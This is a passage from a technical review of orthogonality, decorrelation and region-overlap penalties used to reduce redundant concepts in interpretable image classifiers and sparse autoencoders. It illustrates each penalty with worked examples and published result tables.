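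Separating the prototypes of all classes is harder. A typical ProtoPNet for 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes of 128 numbers each, so they cannot all be at right angles to each other, and the Welch bound is 0.086. The bound rises only to 0.088 with 10,000 prototypes, so it gives little support to Wang and colleagues' argument that orthogonality becomes harder with more classes. With more classes, a good arrangement may still be harder to find during training, which the bound does not measure.

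Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, measured how distinct the prototypes of three such classifiers are. They trained all three, each using a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, on four datasets of birds, other animals and cars. For each test image, they compared where the five most active prototypes appeared in the feature map. They also calculated the cosine distances between prototypes, and between the activation vectors that best matched them.

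ProtoPNet's prototypes were close to one another and often responded in the same places. Schlinge and colleagues concluded that the prototypes contained similar information instead of representing distinct object parts. On the bird dataset, an image activated an average of 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes to at least a tenth of the strongest response.

ProtoPool, the second classifier, lets classes share prototypes and includes an orthogonality loss, but its prototypes were no more distinct. On most of the datasets, sharing seemed to compress the activation space even further. Each class has several slots, and training assigns a prototype to each. The loss compares these assignments rather than the prototypes themselves, which makes the result less surprising. It penalizes the cosines between assignments so that a class does not fill two slots with the same prototype. If one slot holds prototype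 17 and another holds prototype 42, the cosine is 0, even if both prototypes respond to white heads.

The third classifier, PIPNet, has no orthogonality loss, but its prototypes showed almost perfect separation by position. It treats each channel of the last feature map as a prototype and applies a softmax across the channels, which makes their values at each position add up to 1. Two copies of a prototype therefore cannot both respond strongly to the same white head. But one could still respond in some photographs and the other in the rest. PIPNet was also the most accurate of the three on birds, at 74.0%, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool.

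These comparisons do not isolate the effect of an orthogonality loss, because the classifiers differ in many other ways. Schlinge and colleagues also departed from the original training procedures and expected this to lower performance. They did not test TesNet or Deformable ProtoPNet, whose losses act directly on the concept vectors.

### A concept network on top of a classifier

*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct comparison. Its method, VisCoIN, leaves a trained ResNet50 unchanged and adds a small network that turns the outputs of three ResNet50 layers into concept activations. A linear layer predicts the class from these activations. A second trained component converts them into the input of a pretrained image generator, which reconstructs the photograph. A user can raise one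 concept's activation fourfold and see what changes in the picture, such as the size of a bird's red eye.

The small network's final convolution has one column of weights per concept, which determines how much each incoming feature map contributes to that concept. The orthogonality loss rescales the columns to length 1 and pushes them towards right angles with one another, so that different concepts rely on different feature maps. Parekh and colleagues introduced it after noticing that several concepts important to one class often captured the same property.

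They trained VisCoIN with 256 concepts on the bird photographs of CUB-200, with and without the loss:

| Measure | With the loss | Without the loss | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.44% | 79.25% | Higher |
| Squared pixel error | 0.161 | 0.171 | Lower |
| Perceptual difference (LPIPS) | 0.545 | 0.556 | Lower |
| Distance between image collections (FID) | 15.85 | 9.43 | Lower |

Accuracy differs by about 11 test images, too few to show that the loss helps. With the loss, the reconstructions were slightly closer to the original photographs, but FID, which compares the whole set of reconstructions with the whole set of real images, became clearly worse.

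The increase in FID may matter little for the explanations. When Parekh and colleagues doubled the weight of a different loss term, FID improved to 8.84 even though the reconstructions looked less like the originals. They therefore trust the perceptual difference more than FID, since a user has to recognise the original bird in the reconstruction.

Their evidence that the loss reduces redundancy is their own observations of the concepts. The table contains no measure of overlap, such as the cosine or correlation between concepts, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Two concepts can also be redundant when their columns are at right angles. For example, if feature maps 40 and 90 both respond to white heads, one concept can use map 40 and another map 90, and the cosine between their columns is 0. Preventing this requires a condition on the activations, as in concept whitening.

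### All pairs in a sparse autoencoder

In a sparse autoencoder, the concept vectors are the columns of the decoder, the matrix that turns feature values back into an activation. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) credits Till (2024) with one argument for keeping these vectors nearly orthogonal. An activation can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, so an autoencoder whose vectors are far from orthogonal may fail to recover the features that the network actually uses.

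Sparsity may already bring concept vectors closer to right angles. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) found that sparsity made the vectors approximately orthogonal in autoencoders for three language models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. However, it measured orthogonality with an inner product adjusted to the dictionary, and vectors can be nearly orthogonal by that measure without being so by the ordinary cosine.

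The most direct method is to add the basic penalty to the training loss. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) does this with autoencoders for language models, training them on the sum of a reconstruction error and a penalty on the dot products between decoder vectors. The penalty uses only the lower triangle of the dot-product matrix, so each pair is counted once.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, compare encoder vectors with decoder vectors instead. Their autoencoder has a top level for general concepts, such as "dog", and attaches a small second autoencoder to each of them for narrower ones, such as "corgi". The narrow concepts can become active only when the general one is. If $E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder of the top level, with $m$ entries, the bi-orthogonality penalty is

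$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ortho}} = \frac{\lVert ED - \mathrm{diag}(ED) \rVert_F}{m^2 - m}$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of $ED$ is the dot product of the vector that detects concept $i$ and the vector that adds concept $j$ to the reconstruction. If this entry is zero, feeding the reconstruction back into the encoder would give concept $i$ the same value whether or not concept $j$ had been active. For two copies of "dog", the entries would be nonzero, because each copy would detect what the other had added.

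Muchane and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, a language model, which they ran on Wikipedia articles in several languages. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations better than a standard one did, but this comparison tests the whole architecture, not the penalty alone. They intended the penalty to discourage redundant concepts and make concepts easier to combine, but say they are unsure whether it does, since it is unclear how to measure this. They found that it greatly reduced the number of dead entries, which never become active, but they do not consider it crucial.

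### OrtSAE and nearest neighbours

A dictionary with 65,536 vectors has more than two billion pairs, and nearly all of them overlap too little to cause problems. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) therefore penalises each decoder vector only for its cosine similarity with the most similar other vector. To save computation, it also divides the dictionary randomly into chunks, searches for the most similar vector only within each chunk, and applies the penalty only at intervals.

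*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopted this procedure for its own penalty and retrained OrtSAE for comparison. It used chunks of 8,192 vectors and applied the penalties every fifth training step. Two copies have a one-in-eight chance of landing in the same chunk, so they are compared about once every 40 steps. Over a long training run, this is frequent enough for the penalty to act on most pairs.

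All the autoencoders in the table below have 65,536 entries and allow an average of 100 active entries per input. The first model is Gemma 2-2B at layer 12, with results averaged over five training runs. The others are Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B at layer 20. All three are language models, and the main experiments used 500 million tokens of web text.

| Model | Penalty | Average highest cosine | Absorption rate | Reconstruction score |
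|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 0.3325 | 0.1908 | 0.9621 |
| Gemma | OrtSAE | 0.1038 | 0.0819 | 0.9615 |
| Gemma | C²R | 0.0991 | 0.0656 | 0.9628 |
| Qwen | None | 0.2677 | 0.0074 | 0.9889 |
| Qwen | OrtSAE | 0.0945 | 0.0034 | 0.9886 |
| Qwen | C²R | 0.0675 | 0.0018 | 0.9874 |
| Llama | None | 0.3334 | 0.1470 | 0.9860 |
| Llama | OrtSAE | 0.1200 | 0.0979 | 0.9859 |
| Llama | C²R | 0.0816 | 0.0410 | 0.9858 |

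The average highest cosine measures redundancy. It is the cosine between each vector and its most similar neighbour, averaged over the dictionary. The absorption rate is how often a general entry stays inactive because a specific one has taken over its role. The reconstruction score compares the language model's output before and after the autoencoder replaces the model's activations. It is 1 if the output does not change and 0 if the replacement does as much damage as deleting the activations.

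In Gemma, OrtSAE reduced the average cosine similarity between each vector and its closest neighbour by 69% and the absorption rate by more than half, with almost no change in reconstruction. It also left 4.6% of the dictionary (about 3,000 entries) dead, compared with 0.06% without the penalty. Dead vectors can point anywhere without affecting the reconstruction, but there were too few to explain the drop in similarity.

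Without a penalty, the average cosine of 0.33 corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees, and vectors that far apart are not close to being duplicates. The average does not indicate how many pairs had cosines above 0.9, for example, so most of the decrease may have come from moderately similar vectors.

Gemma 2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions. By a rough calculation, 65,536 random vectors with that many dimensions would have an average highest cosine of about 0.09. OrtSAE and C²R reach 0.10 in this model, so by this measure they leave hardly any overlap beyond what chance would produce.

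### C²R and fragments of one feature

OrtSAE's penalty depends only on the decoder, so it is the same for two similar vectors whether they are active all the time or almost never. C²R also uses the activations. For each entry $i$, it finds the entry $j$ with the most similar decoder vector and calculates

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{C^2R}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0, \cos(w_i, w_j))^2\,\bigl(\lVert Z_i\rVert + \lVert Z_j\rVert\bigr)$$

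Here $k$ is the size of the dictionary, $w_i$ is a decoder vector and $Z_i$ lists entry $i$'s activations on all the inputs in the batch. The squared cosine is a weight that is zero for vectors at right angles or pointing in opposite directions, so C²R applies only to pairs that could be fragments of one feature.

The second factor makes it costly to divide a feature between entries that take turns. Suppose two photographs each contain six units of "white head":

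| Representation | Activations of the two entries | Sum of the activations | Sum of the lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | (6, 6) and (0, 0) | 12 | 8.49 |
| Two copies that take turns | (6, 0) and (0, 6) | 12 | 12 |
| Two copies that share each photograph | (3, 3) and (3, 3) | 12 | 8.49 |

The ordinary sparsity penalty is the same whether a concept has a single entry, two copies that activate on different photographs, or two copies that share the activation on every photograph. The sum of the lengths is higher when the copies activate on different photographs, and training can lower it by moving the activations into one entry. But the sum is the same for a single entry as for two copies that share every photograph, so C²R relies on the cosine weight to push those copies' vectors apart.

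The same mechanism opposes absorption, which ordinary sparsity favours. Suppose a batch contains nine birds without white heads and two with them. If "bird" and "white head" have separate entries with activations of 1, the sum of the lengths is 4.73. If a combined entry with an activation of 1.41 replaces both for the two white-headed birds, the sum rises to 5, so the penalty favours separate entries. The cosine weight strengthens this effect, because it is 0 for separate entries at right angles and 0.5 after absorption.

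The sum of the lengths is not always lower with separate entries. For example, absorption could lower it if white-headed birds made up most of the batch. Jin and colleagues derived the condition under which the sum discourages absorption, and found that this condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs they tested.

C²R's results in Gemma were close to OrtSAE's. Its average highest cosine was slightly but consistently lower. Its absorption rate was also lower, at 0.066 ± 0.019 compared with 0.082 ± 0.020, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. C²R's advantage was larger in the other two models, though the table gives no margins of error for them, and in Qwen it came with slightly worse reconstruction. C²R left only 0.9% of the entries dead in Gemma, which fits the researchers' explanation that it pushes rarely active entries less strongly and gives them time to develop.

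The penalty had to be restricted to suspiciously similar pairs of vectors. When Jin and colleagues applied it to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, the average highest cosine rose to 0.57, well above its value with no penalty. Removing the cosine weight lowered the reconstruction score from 0.96 to 0.84. Both changes forced unrelated features to merge.

Raising the penalty's weight from 5 to 10 lowered the average highest cosine from 0.099 to 0.078, but it also lowered the reconstruction score from 0.963 to 0.952. A cosine of 0.078 is below the estimate for random vectors, so at this weight the penalty probably rearranges distinct features as well as removing fragments.

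Better separation seems to help more with changing a model's behaviour than with describing its concepts. Jin and colleagues had one language model describe entries and another predict from the descriptions when each entry would be active. The predictions scored 0.931 both with C²R and without a penalty, so lower redundancy did not make the entries easier to describe. In a test that deletes entries to remove a misleading association from a classifier, the score rose from 0.035 without a penalty to 0.086 with OrtSAE and 0.105 with C²R.

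### Separation without a penalty

An autoencoder can also avoid some overlap through the way it chooses its entries. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which selects one entry at a time. After each selection, it subtracts that entry's contribution from the activation, then selects the entry that best fits the remainder.

Suppose the dictionary contains two identical vectors for "white head" and the activation contains six units of it. Once the autoencoder has selected one copy, the remainder is at a right angle to both, so selecting the other would not improve the reconstruction. It cannot assign three units to each. The dictionary does not have to be orthogonal, and vectors for a general concept and a narrower one can remain similar. However, because each activation is decomposed separately, the autoencoder can still select one of two nearly identical vectors for one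 photograph and the other for another.

### From language models to vision networks

The reductions measured for OrtSAE and C²R and the evidence on the bi-orthogonality penalty all come from language models. Vision autoencoders may respond differently, since the one that Michaud and colleagues examined for Inception-v1 had more nearly parallel vectors than those for Gemma 2. If these vectors are duplicates, an orthogonality penalty could help more in vision. But if they divide up a continuous property, such as the angle of a curve, the penalty would push apart detectors that should be similar. Two curve detectors whose vectors are 15 degrees apart have a squared cosine of 0.93, so C²R would penalise them almost as heavily as exact copies.

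The test for absorption also needs a visual counterpart. In language models, it checks whether an entry for words that start with a certain letter fails to respond to some of those words. A vision version could use images labelled at two levels, such as "bird" and "white-headed bird", and check whether the "bird" entry stays active for white-headed birds.

The aircraft autoencoder would be a convenient place to start, because its training objective has only reconstruction and sparsity terms. One could retrain it with OrtSAE's or C²R's penalty, count the pairs of concept vectors with a cosine above 0.9, and check whether the classifier still recognises the aircraft from the reconstructed activations. Among 8,192 random vectors in 768 dimensions, each vector's highest cosine with any other would average about 0.14. A penalty strong enough to push the dictionary well below that level would probably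 move the vectors of distinct concepts as well as those of duplicates.

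## Penalties on concept activations and on image regions

Concept vectors at right angles can still respond to the same photographs, so some penalties act on the concepts' activations. A decorrelation penalty grows when the activations of two concepts rise and fall together over a batch of images. Other penalties compare the image segments that concepts cover, or the features inside those segments.

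### Covariance and correlation as losses

The basic decorrelation penalty is DeCov, which Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues introduced in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015). They wanted classifiers to perform better on new images and were not trying to explain them. If $a_i^n$ is the activation of unit $i$ on image $n$ in a batch of $N$ images, and $\bar a_i$ is the unit's average, the penalty is

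$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (a_i^n - \bar a_i)(a_j^n - \bar a_j), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DeCov}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

The channels $(1,2,3,4)$ and $(2,1,4,3)$ have a covariance of 0.75, which gives a DeCov penalty of 0.56. Halving every activation reduces the penalty to 0.035 but leaves the correlation at 0.6. A network can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate.

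Barlow Twins, from a 2021 paper of that name by Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, avoids this by using correlations. It trains a network without labels on two distorted versions of each image, for example with different crops and colours. $R_{ij}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ on the first versions and feature $j$ on the second:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - R_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_{i \ne j} R_{ij}^2$$

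The first sum makes each feature respond similarly to both versions of an image. The second sum is the decorrelation penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Dividing by the standard deviations prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations.

### Uncorrelated, but not independent or at right angles

Consider a layer with two channels and two concepts. "White plumage" is the first channel, so its vector is $(1,0)$. "Plumage of one colour" is the sum of both channels, so its vector is $(1,1)$.

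| Photograph | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | White plumage | Plumage of one colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Magpie | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Another magpie | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With their averages subtracted, the concepts' activations are $(-1,0,0,1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,1)$. Their products add up to 0, so the correlation is 0 and a decorrelation penalty has no effect on the pair. But the concepts are not independent, because the amount of white in these photographs determines whether the plumage has one colour. The angle between the concept vectors is also only 45 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.71.

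The two channels, by contrast, are at right angles but have a correlation of −0.58. An orthogonality penalty would push the two concepts apart without affecting the channels, while a decorrelation penalty would affect only the channels.

### Concept whitening, and a wheel on a road

Zhi Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, make decorrelation part of the network instead of adding a penalty. They replace one of its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel separately, with a module that works on all channels together. For an activation vector $z$ with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the module computes

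$$\hat z = Q^{\mathsf T} W (z - \mu), \qquad W\Sigma W^{\mathsf T} = I, \qquad Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, so every axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated. Rotating whitened activations keeps them whitened, so the researchers can choose the rotation $Q$ freely. They supply example images for each named concept and rotate the axes so that the examples of concept $j$ activate axis $j$ as strongly as possible. Training alternates between this step and ordinary classification.

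In a whitened layer, the correlation between the activations of two concepts equals the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so the activations are uncorrelated exactly when the vectors are orthogonal. This holds over the samples that the module whitens. In a convolutional layer, those samples are spatial positions, so the concepts' highest activations per image can still be correlated.

Whitening has a drawback when two concepts really do occur together. Suppose 100 photographs contain wheels and roads in the combinations shown below, and a layer has one accurate detector for each concept. The detectors have a correlation of 0.8. The last two columns give their values after whitening that treats both detectors alike.

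| Photograph | Number | Wheel | Road | Whitened wheel | Whitened road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel on a road | 45 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wheel, no road | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.24 | −2.24 |
| Road, no wheel | 5 | 0 | 1 | −2.24 | 2.24 |
| Neither | 45 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The whitened wheel axis responds three times as strongly to a wheel indoors as to a wheel on a road, and its response is lower for an empty road than for a photograph with neither a wheel nor a road. The axis is labelled "wheel" but now represents something closer to "wheel without a road". Another rotation could restore the wheel detector exactly, but the second axis would then represent only the part of the road signal that can't be predicted from the wheel signal.

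A penalty is less strict than whitening because training trades it off against the classification loss. If the classifier needs accurate detectors for wheels and roads, training reaches a compromise that depends on the penalty's weight. Changing the photographs is safer, because with 25 of each kind, the original detectors have a correlation of 0 and the penalty doesn't change them.

### An autoencoder without a decoder

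In most of these methods, decorrelation supplements another loss that gives the features their content. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, relies on it more heavily. Reconstruction keeps the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder from becoming useless, but Oursland's model has no decoder and no reconstruction error. A single layer followed by ReLU turns an image into $K$ distances $d_j$, where a low value means that the image matches component $j$, and the loss has three terms:

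$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sum_j e^{-d_j} \;-\; \sum_j \log \mathrm{Var}(d_j) \;+\; \lVert \mathrm{Corr}(d) - I\rVert_F^2$$

The first term is low when at least one component matches the image. The second rises without limit as a component's variance approaches zero, so no component can give the same output for every image. The third adds up the squared correlations between different components.

Oursland tested the terms with 64 components on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits:

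| Terms in the loss | Dead components | Sum of squared correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 64 | Not given |
| Matching and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| Matching, variance and decorrelation | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and decorrelation | 0 | 28 |

The variance term keeps the components active, but many of them then carry similar information. Oursland exaggerates in calling them nearly identical. Sixty-four exact copies would score 4,032, while their score of 1,875 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.68. With the decorrelation term, the typical correlation falls to 0.08. If the score comes from single batches of 128 images, unrelated components would score about 32 by chance, so hardly any linear overlap remains.

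Training minimises this same score. As a separate check, a linear classifier trained on the features reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for features from a standard sparse autoencoder of the same width and about 92% for raw pixels. Oursland did not report this accuracy for the version without decorrelation, so the comparison evaluates the whole design, not the decorrelation term alone.

The usual sparsity penalty, on the sum of activations, does not discourage duplicate entries, because the sum does not rise when two copies share one entry's activation. Oursland, however, says that a standard autoencoder avoids duplicates because the sparsity penalty suppresses a copy that does not improve the reconstruction. An explicit decorrelation term does penalize duplicates, since the two copies have a correlation of 1.

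Decorrelation did not reduce the model to one component per digit. It learned separate components for vertical and slanted 1s, and for round and angular 2s, which match different images. Whether these count as duplicates depends on how fine the explanation should be. The model learned from pixels and had far fewer components than a typical dictionary. Nobody has yet shown that decorrelation can replace reconstruction on the activations of a large vision network.

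### Penalising shared words

Two of the clearest experiments on overlapping regions come from language models, where a region is a run of words. Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, describe ConRAT, a model that predicts whether a review is positive. For each of $K$ concepts, it selects $\ell$ consecutive words, and it bases its prediction on these selections. The matrix $M$ has one row per concept, with a 1 for every selected word and a 0 elsewhere. The overlap penalty is

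$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{overlap}} = \lVert MM^{\mathsf T} - \ell I\rVert_F^2$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of $MM^{\mathsf T}$ is the number of words that concepts $i$ and $j$ share. If each concept has ten selected words, two concepts that share four of them add $2 \times 4^2 = 32$ to the penalty, and two that share all ten add 200.

This penalty can be low even when concepts select different sentences about the same thing, so Antognini and Faltings add a diversity penalty, the average cosine between the concepts' representations. Positive and negative cosines can cancel in this average, so it can be low even when some concepts are identical. If two concepts have the vector $v$ and two others have $-v$, the average is −1/3, the lowest possible for four vectors. Squaring the cosines would prevent this.

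The researchers removed each penalty in turn from a model with five concepts, trained on beer reviews. They compared its selections with the passages that people had marked as being about appearance, aroma, palate, taste or the overall impression:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 89.64% | 47.60 | 19.23 | 26.90 |
| No overlap penalty | 91.05% | 31.50 | 13.16 | 18.37 |
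| No diversity penalty | 90.85% | 34.49 | 11.69 | 16.95 |

Without the overlap penalty, F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by about a third, while accuracy rose by 1.4 points. Antognini and Faltings attribute the higher accuracy to misleading associations between words and ratings, but did not test this. The penalty may also have lowered accuracy by forcing some concepts away from the most informative sentence.

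The text also has to be long enough for the concepts not to overlap. The reviews average 184 words, so 20 concepts of 20 words each must overlap. F1 was 32.84 with 20 concepts and 44.86 with ten, even though in both cases the researchers kept only the five concepts that overlapped least.

### Guessing which concept selected a region

*EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) separates concepts by what their regions contain. The model selects an excerpt of three to ten words for each concept, determines from the excerpt whether the concept is present, and predicts the topic of the text from these yes-or-no answers. A second classifier receives only the excerpt and predicts which concept it was selected for, and this classifier's error is part of the training loss.

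If two concepts select the same kind of excerpt equally often, the second classifier can only guess between them, and its loss on their excerpts cannot fall below $\log 2$, or 0.69. Training can reduce the loss by giving the concepts different content. This loss also penalizes duplicate concepts that never share a word, which ConRAT's overlap penalty does not.

To measure the effect, Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained a new classifier on the excerpts after the model was finished. They compared a version of the concept classifier with no extra loss to one with a sparsity penalty on the number of active concepts. All models had ten concepts.

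| Data | Extra loss | Topic accuracy | Concept accuracy | Active concepts per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | None | 97.4% | 25.9% | 5.5 |
| DBPedia | Sparsity | 96.5% | 44% | 3.1 |
| DBPedia | Concept classifier | 97.0% | 82.4% | 3.5 |
| AG News | None | 88.2% | 31.0% | 5.2 |
| AG News | Sparsity | 86.3% | 56% | 2.2 |
| AG News | Concept classifier | 87.5% | 78% | 2.4 |

The concept classifier made the excerpts much easier to tell apart and lowered topic accuracy by less than one point. It also reduced the number of active concepts, because its loss counts only concepts that are present. Having fewer active concepts cannot explain the whole gain, since the sparsity penalty left about as few active and scored much lower.

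Concepts that a classifier can distinguish may still look redundant to a reader. In AG News, a collection of news articles, concept 5 selected phrases such as "boston and texas" and concept 9 selected "lourdes, france". Both seem to respond mainly to the place names that open a news report.

Bouchacourt and Denoyer also built a version for images, in which the region covered by one position of a convolutional network replaces the excerpt. It classified photographs of birds, cats and dogs with 91.6% accuracy using ten concepts. They did not train it without the concept classifier, so the classifier's benefit for images is unmeasured.

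BotCL, from *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Bowen Wang, Liangzhi Li and colleagues, 2023), has a similar loss for images. Each concept has an attention map that weights every position of the feature map. BotCL uses these weights to average the activation vectors in each image, then averages the results over the images in a batch that contain the concept. The distinctiveness loss is the mean cosine similarity between these averages over all pairs of concepts. It therefore penalizes two concepts that cover separate patches of the same sky, but not a wheel and a road that appear together in every photograph, provided that their activation vectors differ.

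### Dividing an object into parts

Part discovery segments objects into parts, such as heads, wings and tails, without part labels. *SCOPS* (2019) learns one vector per part, shared by all images, and gives each part a channel that marks where it occurs. If some of these vectors are similar, several channels can mark the same part and the segments become noisy.

*PDiscoNet* (2023) learns the parts while it learns to classify, using only the class labels. Each part has an attention map and a vector that summarises the features under it. Three losses shape the parts:

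- The concentration loss keeps each map compact.
- The orthogonality loss lowers the cosine between the vectors of different parts.
- The equivariance loss makes the maps move with the image when it is shifted, rotated or rescaled.

*PDiscoFormer* (2024) applies the approach to vision transformers. It keeps the orthogonality and equivariance losses and adds a presence loss, which requires every part to appear at least once in a batch. Without this loss, training could keep a part from resembling the others by never using it, much as a component can become inactive without a variance term. An entropy loss encourages the model to assign each position clearly to one part. A total variation loss penalises changes in part assignment between neighbouring positions, which makes regions smooth but still allows one part to cover two separate wings.

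Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Patches*, build on *PDiscoNet* in a model called PCMNet. At each position, the maps for all parts and the background add up to 1, so two parts cannot both fully claim the same place. The researchers drop the orthogonality loss and give each part $p$ a learned centre $c_p$. The features of a part should lie within 0.3 of its centre, and for every pair of centres there is a penalty

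$$\max\left(1.5 - \lVert c_p - c_q\rVert,\; 0\right)$$

The penalty is zero once the centres are at least 1.5 apart, so it doesn't push parts that are already distinct further apart. However, it depends only on distance, so centres at $(1,0)$ and $(2.5,0)$ incur no penalty even though they point in the same direction, with a cosine of 1.

With this loss, accuracy on 200 bird species rose from 82.3% to 84.5%. On 196 kinds of cars it reached 86.1%, but the gain is unclear because Alehdaghi and colleagues give the starting accuracy as 81.2% in their table and 84.2% in their text. They did not measure the overlap between parts before and after adding the loss. In a separate test that varied the number of parts, accuracy was highest with seven parts for birds and eight for cars, and declined with more.

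### A colour and a shape in the same place

A penalty that forbids concepts from sharing pixels suits parts, because a pixel on a bird's beak is not also on its wing. But properties such as color and shape can share pixels, as when every pixel of a bird's head is in a region that is both white and round.

If the maps for "white" and "round" must add up to 1, each can have a weight of 0.5 across the head. An entropy loss then pushes one of them towards 0, and the explanation may include "round" but omit "white". The model can also reduce an overlap penalty to zero by assigning the left half of the head to "white" and the right half to "round". Both halves are white and round, so this separation makes the explanation wrong.

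Comparing features does not help when two concepts occupy the same region. If both select the same patch, EDUCE's second classifier receives the same input for each. If both have the same attention map in BotCL, their average vectors are identical and have a cosine of 1. These losses treat a region as if it had only one meaning. A decorrelation penalty can keep two properties of the same region, such as white and round, as long as the training photographs also show each property without the other.

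| Pair of concepts | Decorrelation | Shared pixels | Features of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and road in the same photographs | Penalises | Ignores | Mostly ignores |
| White and round on one head, but separate elsewhere | Mostly ignores | Penalises there | Penalises there |
| Two patches of the same sky | Penalises | Ignores | Penalises |
| Two copies of "white head" that take turns between photographs | Mostly ignores | Ignores | Penalises |

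### Merging regions instead

Overlapping regions can also be merged, as *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) does before training its classifier. For each image, CLIP, a model that compares images with text, selects the most relevant concepts (usually 32) from a list. One pretrained model draws boxes around these concepts, and another turns the boxes into masks. The method discards masks that cover more than half of the image and merges masks whose intersection over union (IoU) exceeds 0.5.

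Merging removes repeated regions without removing any concepts. Each remaining region has a score for every concept on the list, so one region, such as a head, can score highly for both "white" and "round", whereas an overlap penalty forces a choice between them.

The threshold determines which masks count as the same region. Two masks of equal size must share more than two thirds of their pixels to exceed an IoU of 0.5. A bird's head therefore usually stays separate from the whole bird, and two patches of the same sky always stay separate. Chains of similar masks are harder. Suppose three strips have equal height, and each is 10 pixels wide and shifted by 3 pixels from the previous one. Neighbouring strips have an IoU of 0.54, but the first and third have an IoU of only 0.25. A method that merges every pair above the threshold and joins the results will turn all three into one region.

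Eisenberg and colleagues tested regions on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background often suggests the wrong kind of bird. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 71.3% with the regions and 68.7% when the classifier received the whole image as a single region. They also varied the number of regions and the weight of the loss that ties the regions' scores to CLIP's, but they didn't vary the IoU threshold for merging regions, so we don't know how much merging contributed to the gain.

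## Repetition across layers: separating, linking or sharing concepts

Almost all the penalties described so far compare concepts within one layer, so a list of concepts from a whole network can still contain "striped texture" in layers 2, 3 and 4. A researcher can separate the three concepts during training, link them into a chain, or replace them with one entry that all layers share.

The most direct way to separate concepts repeated across layers would be to extend MCPNet's CKA loss to pairs of channel segments in different layers. None of the methods discussed here does this, and it could do harm in networks with skip connections. These connections carry features such as stripes forward, so a later block would have to subtract the stripes to make its layer differ, even if recognising a zebra still depends on them.

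### Linking prototypes in MCPNet-CLL

*MCPNet-CLL*, which Moon and Shin presented in 2025, separates some concepts and links others. It keeps the concept prototypes that Wang and colleagues introduced in MCPNet and adds a cross-layer linking loss with three terms. The published abstract describes these terms without formulas or figures. The equations below are common forms of such terms, and Moon and Shin's own may differ.

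The linking term pulls each prototype towards its closest relative in the next layer. It uses InfoNCE, a loss that falls when one chosen pair is more similar than the alternatives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{link}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(p,\,q^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(p,\,q^+)/\tau} + \sum_{q^-} e^{s(p,\,q^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $p$ is a prototype, $q^+$ is its relative in the next layer, each $q^-$ is another prototype and $s$ is a similarity score. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the loss concentrates on the other prototypes most similar to $p$. Suppose a stripes prototype in layer 2 has a similarity of 0.7 with stripes in layer 3, 0.6 with fence bars and 0.1 with green. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss is 0.75 and lowers the similarity with fence bars 2.7 times as strongly as the similarity with green. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is 0.32 and lowers the similarity with fence bars 148 times as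 strongly. Moon and Shin anneal the temperature, which usually means lowering it gradually during training.

The hard-negative term pushes away prototypes that are similar but unrelated in meaning, such as the fence bars. These are hard to recognise because the method uses no additional labels. Stripes in layer 2 may also have two related concepts in layer 3, "zebra coat" and "striped fabric". If the method links only the closer one, it could wrongly treat the other as a hard negative and push it away.

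The repulsion term keeps prototypes within a layer from collapsing onto the same concept. With a margin $m$, it could take the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{repel}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\; s(p_i, p_j) - m\bigr)$$

If $m$ is 0.5, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the penalty and a pair with a similarity of 0.3 adds nothing. MCPNet's average CKA, by contrast, rewards the network for separating even pairs that are already distinct.

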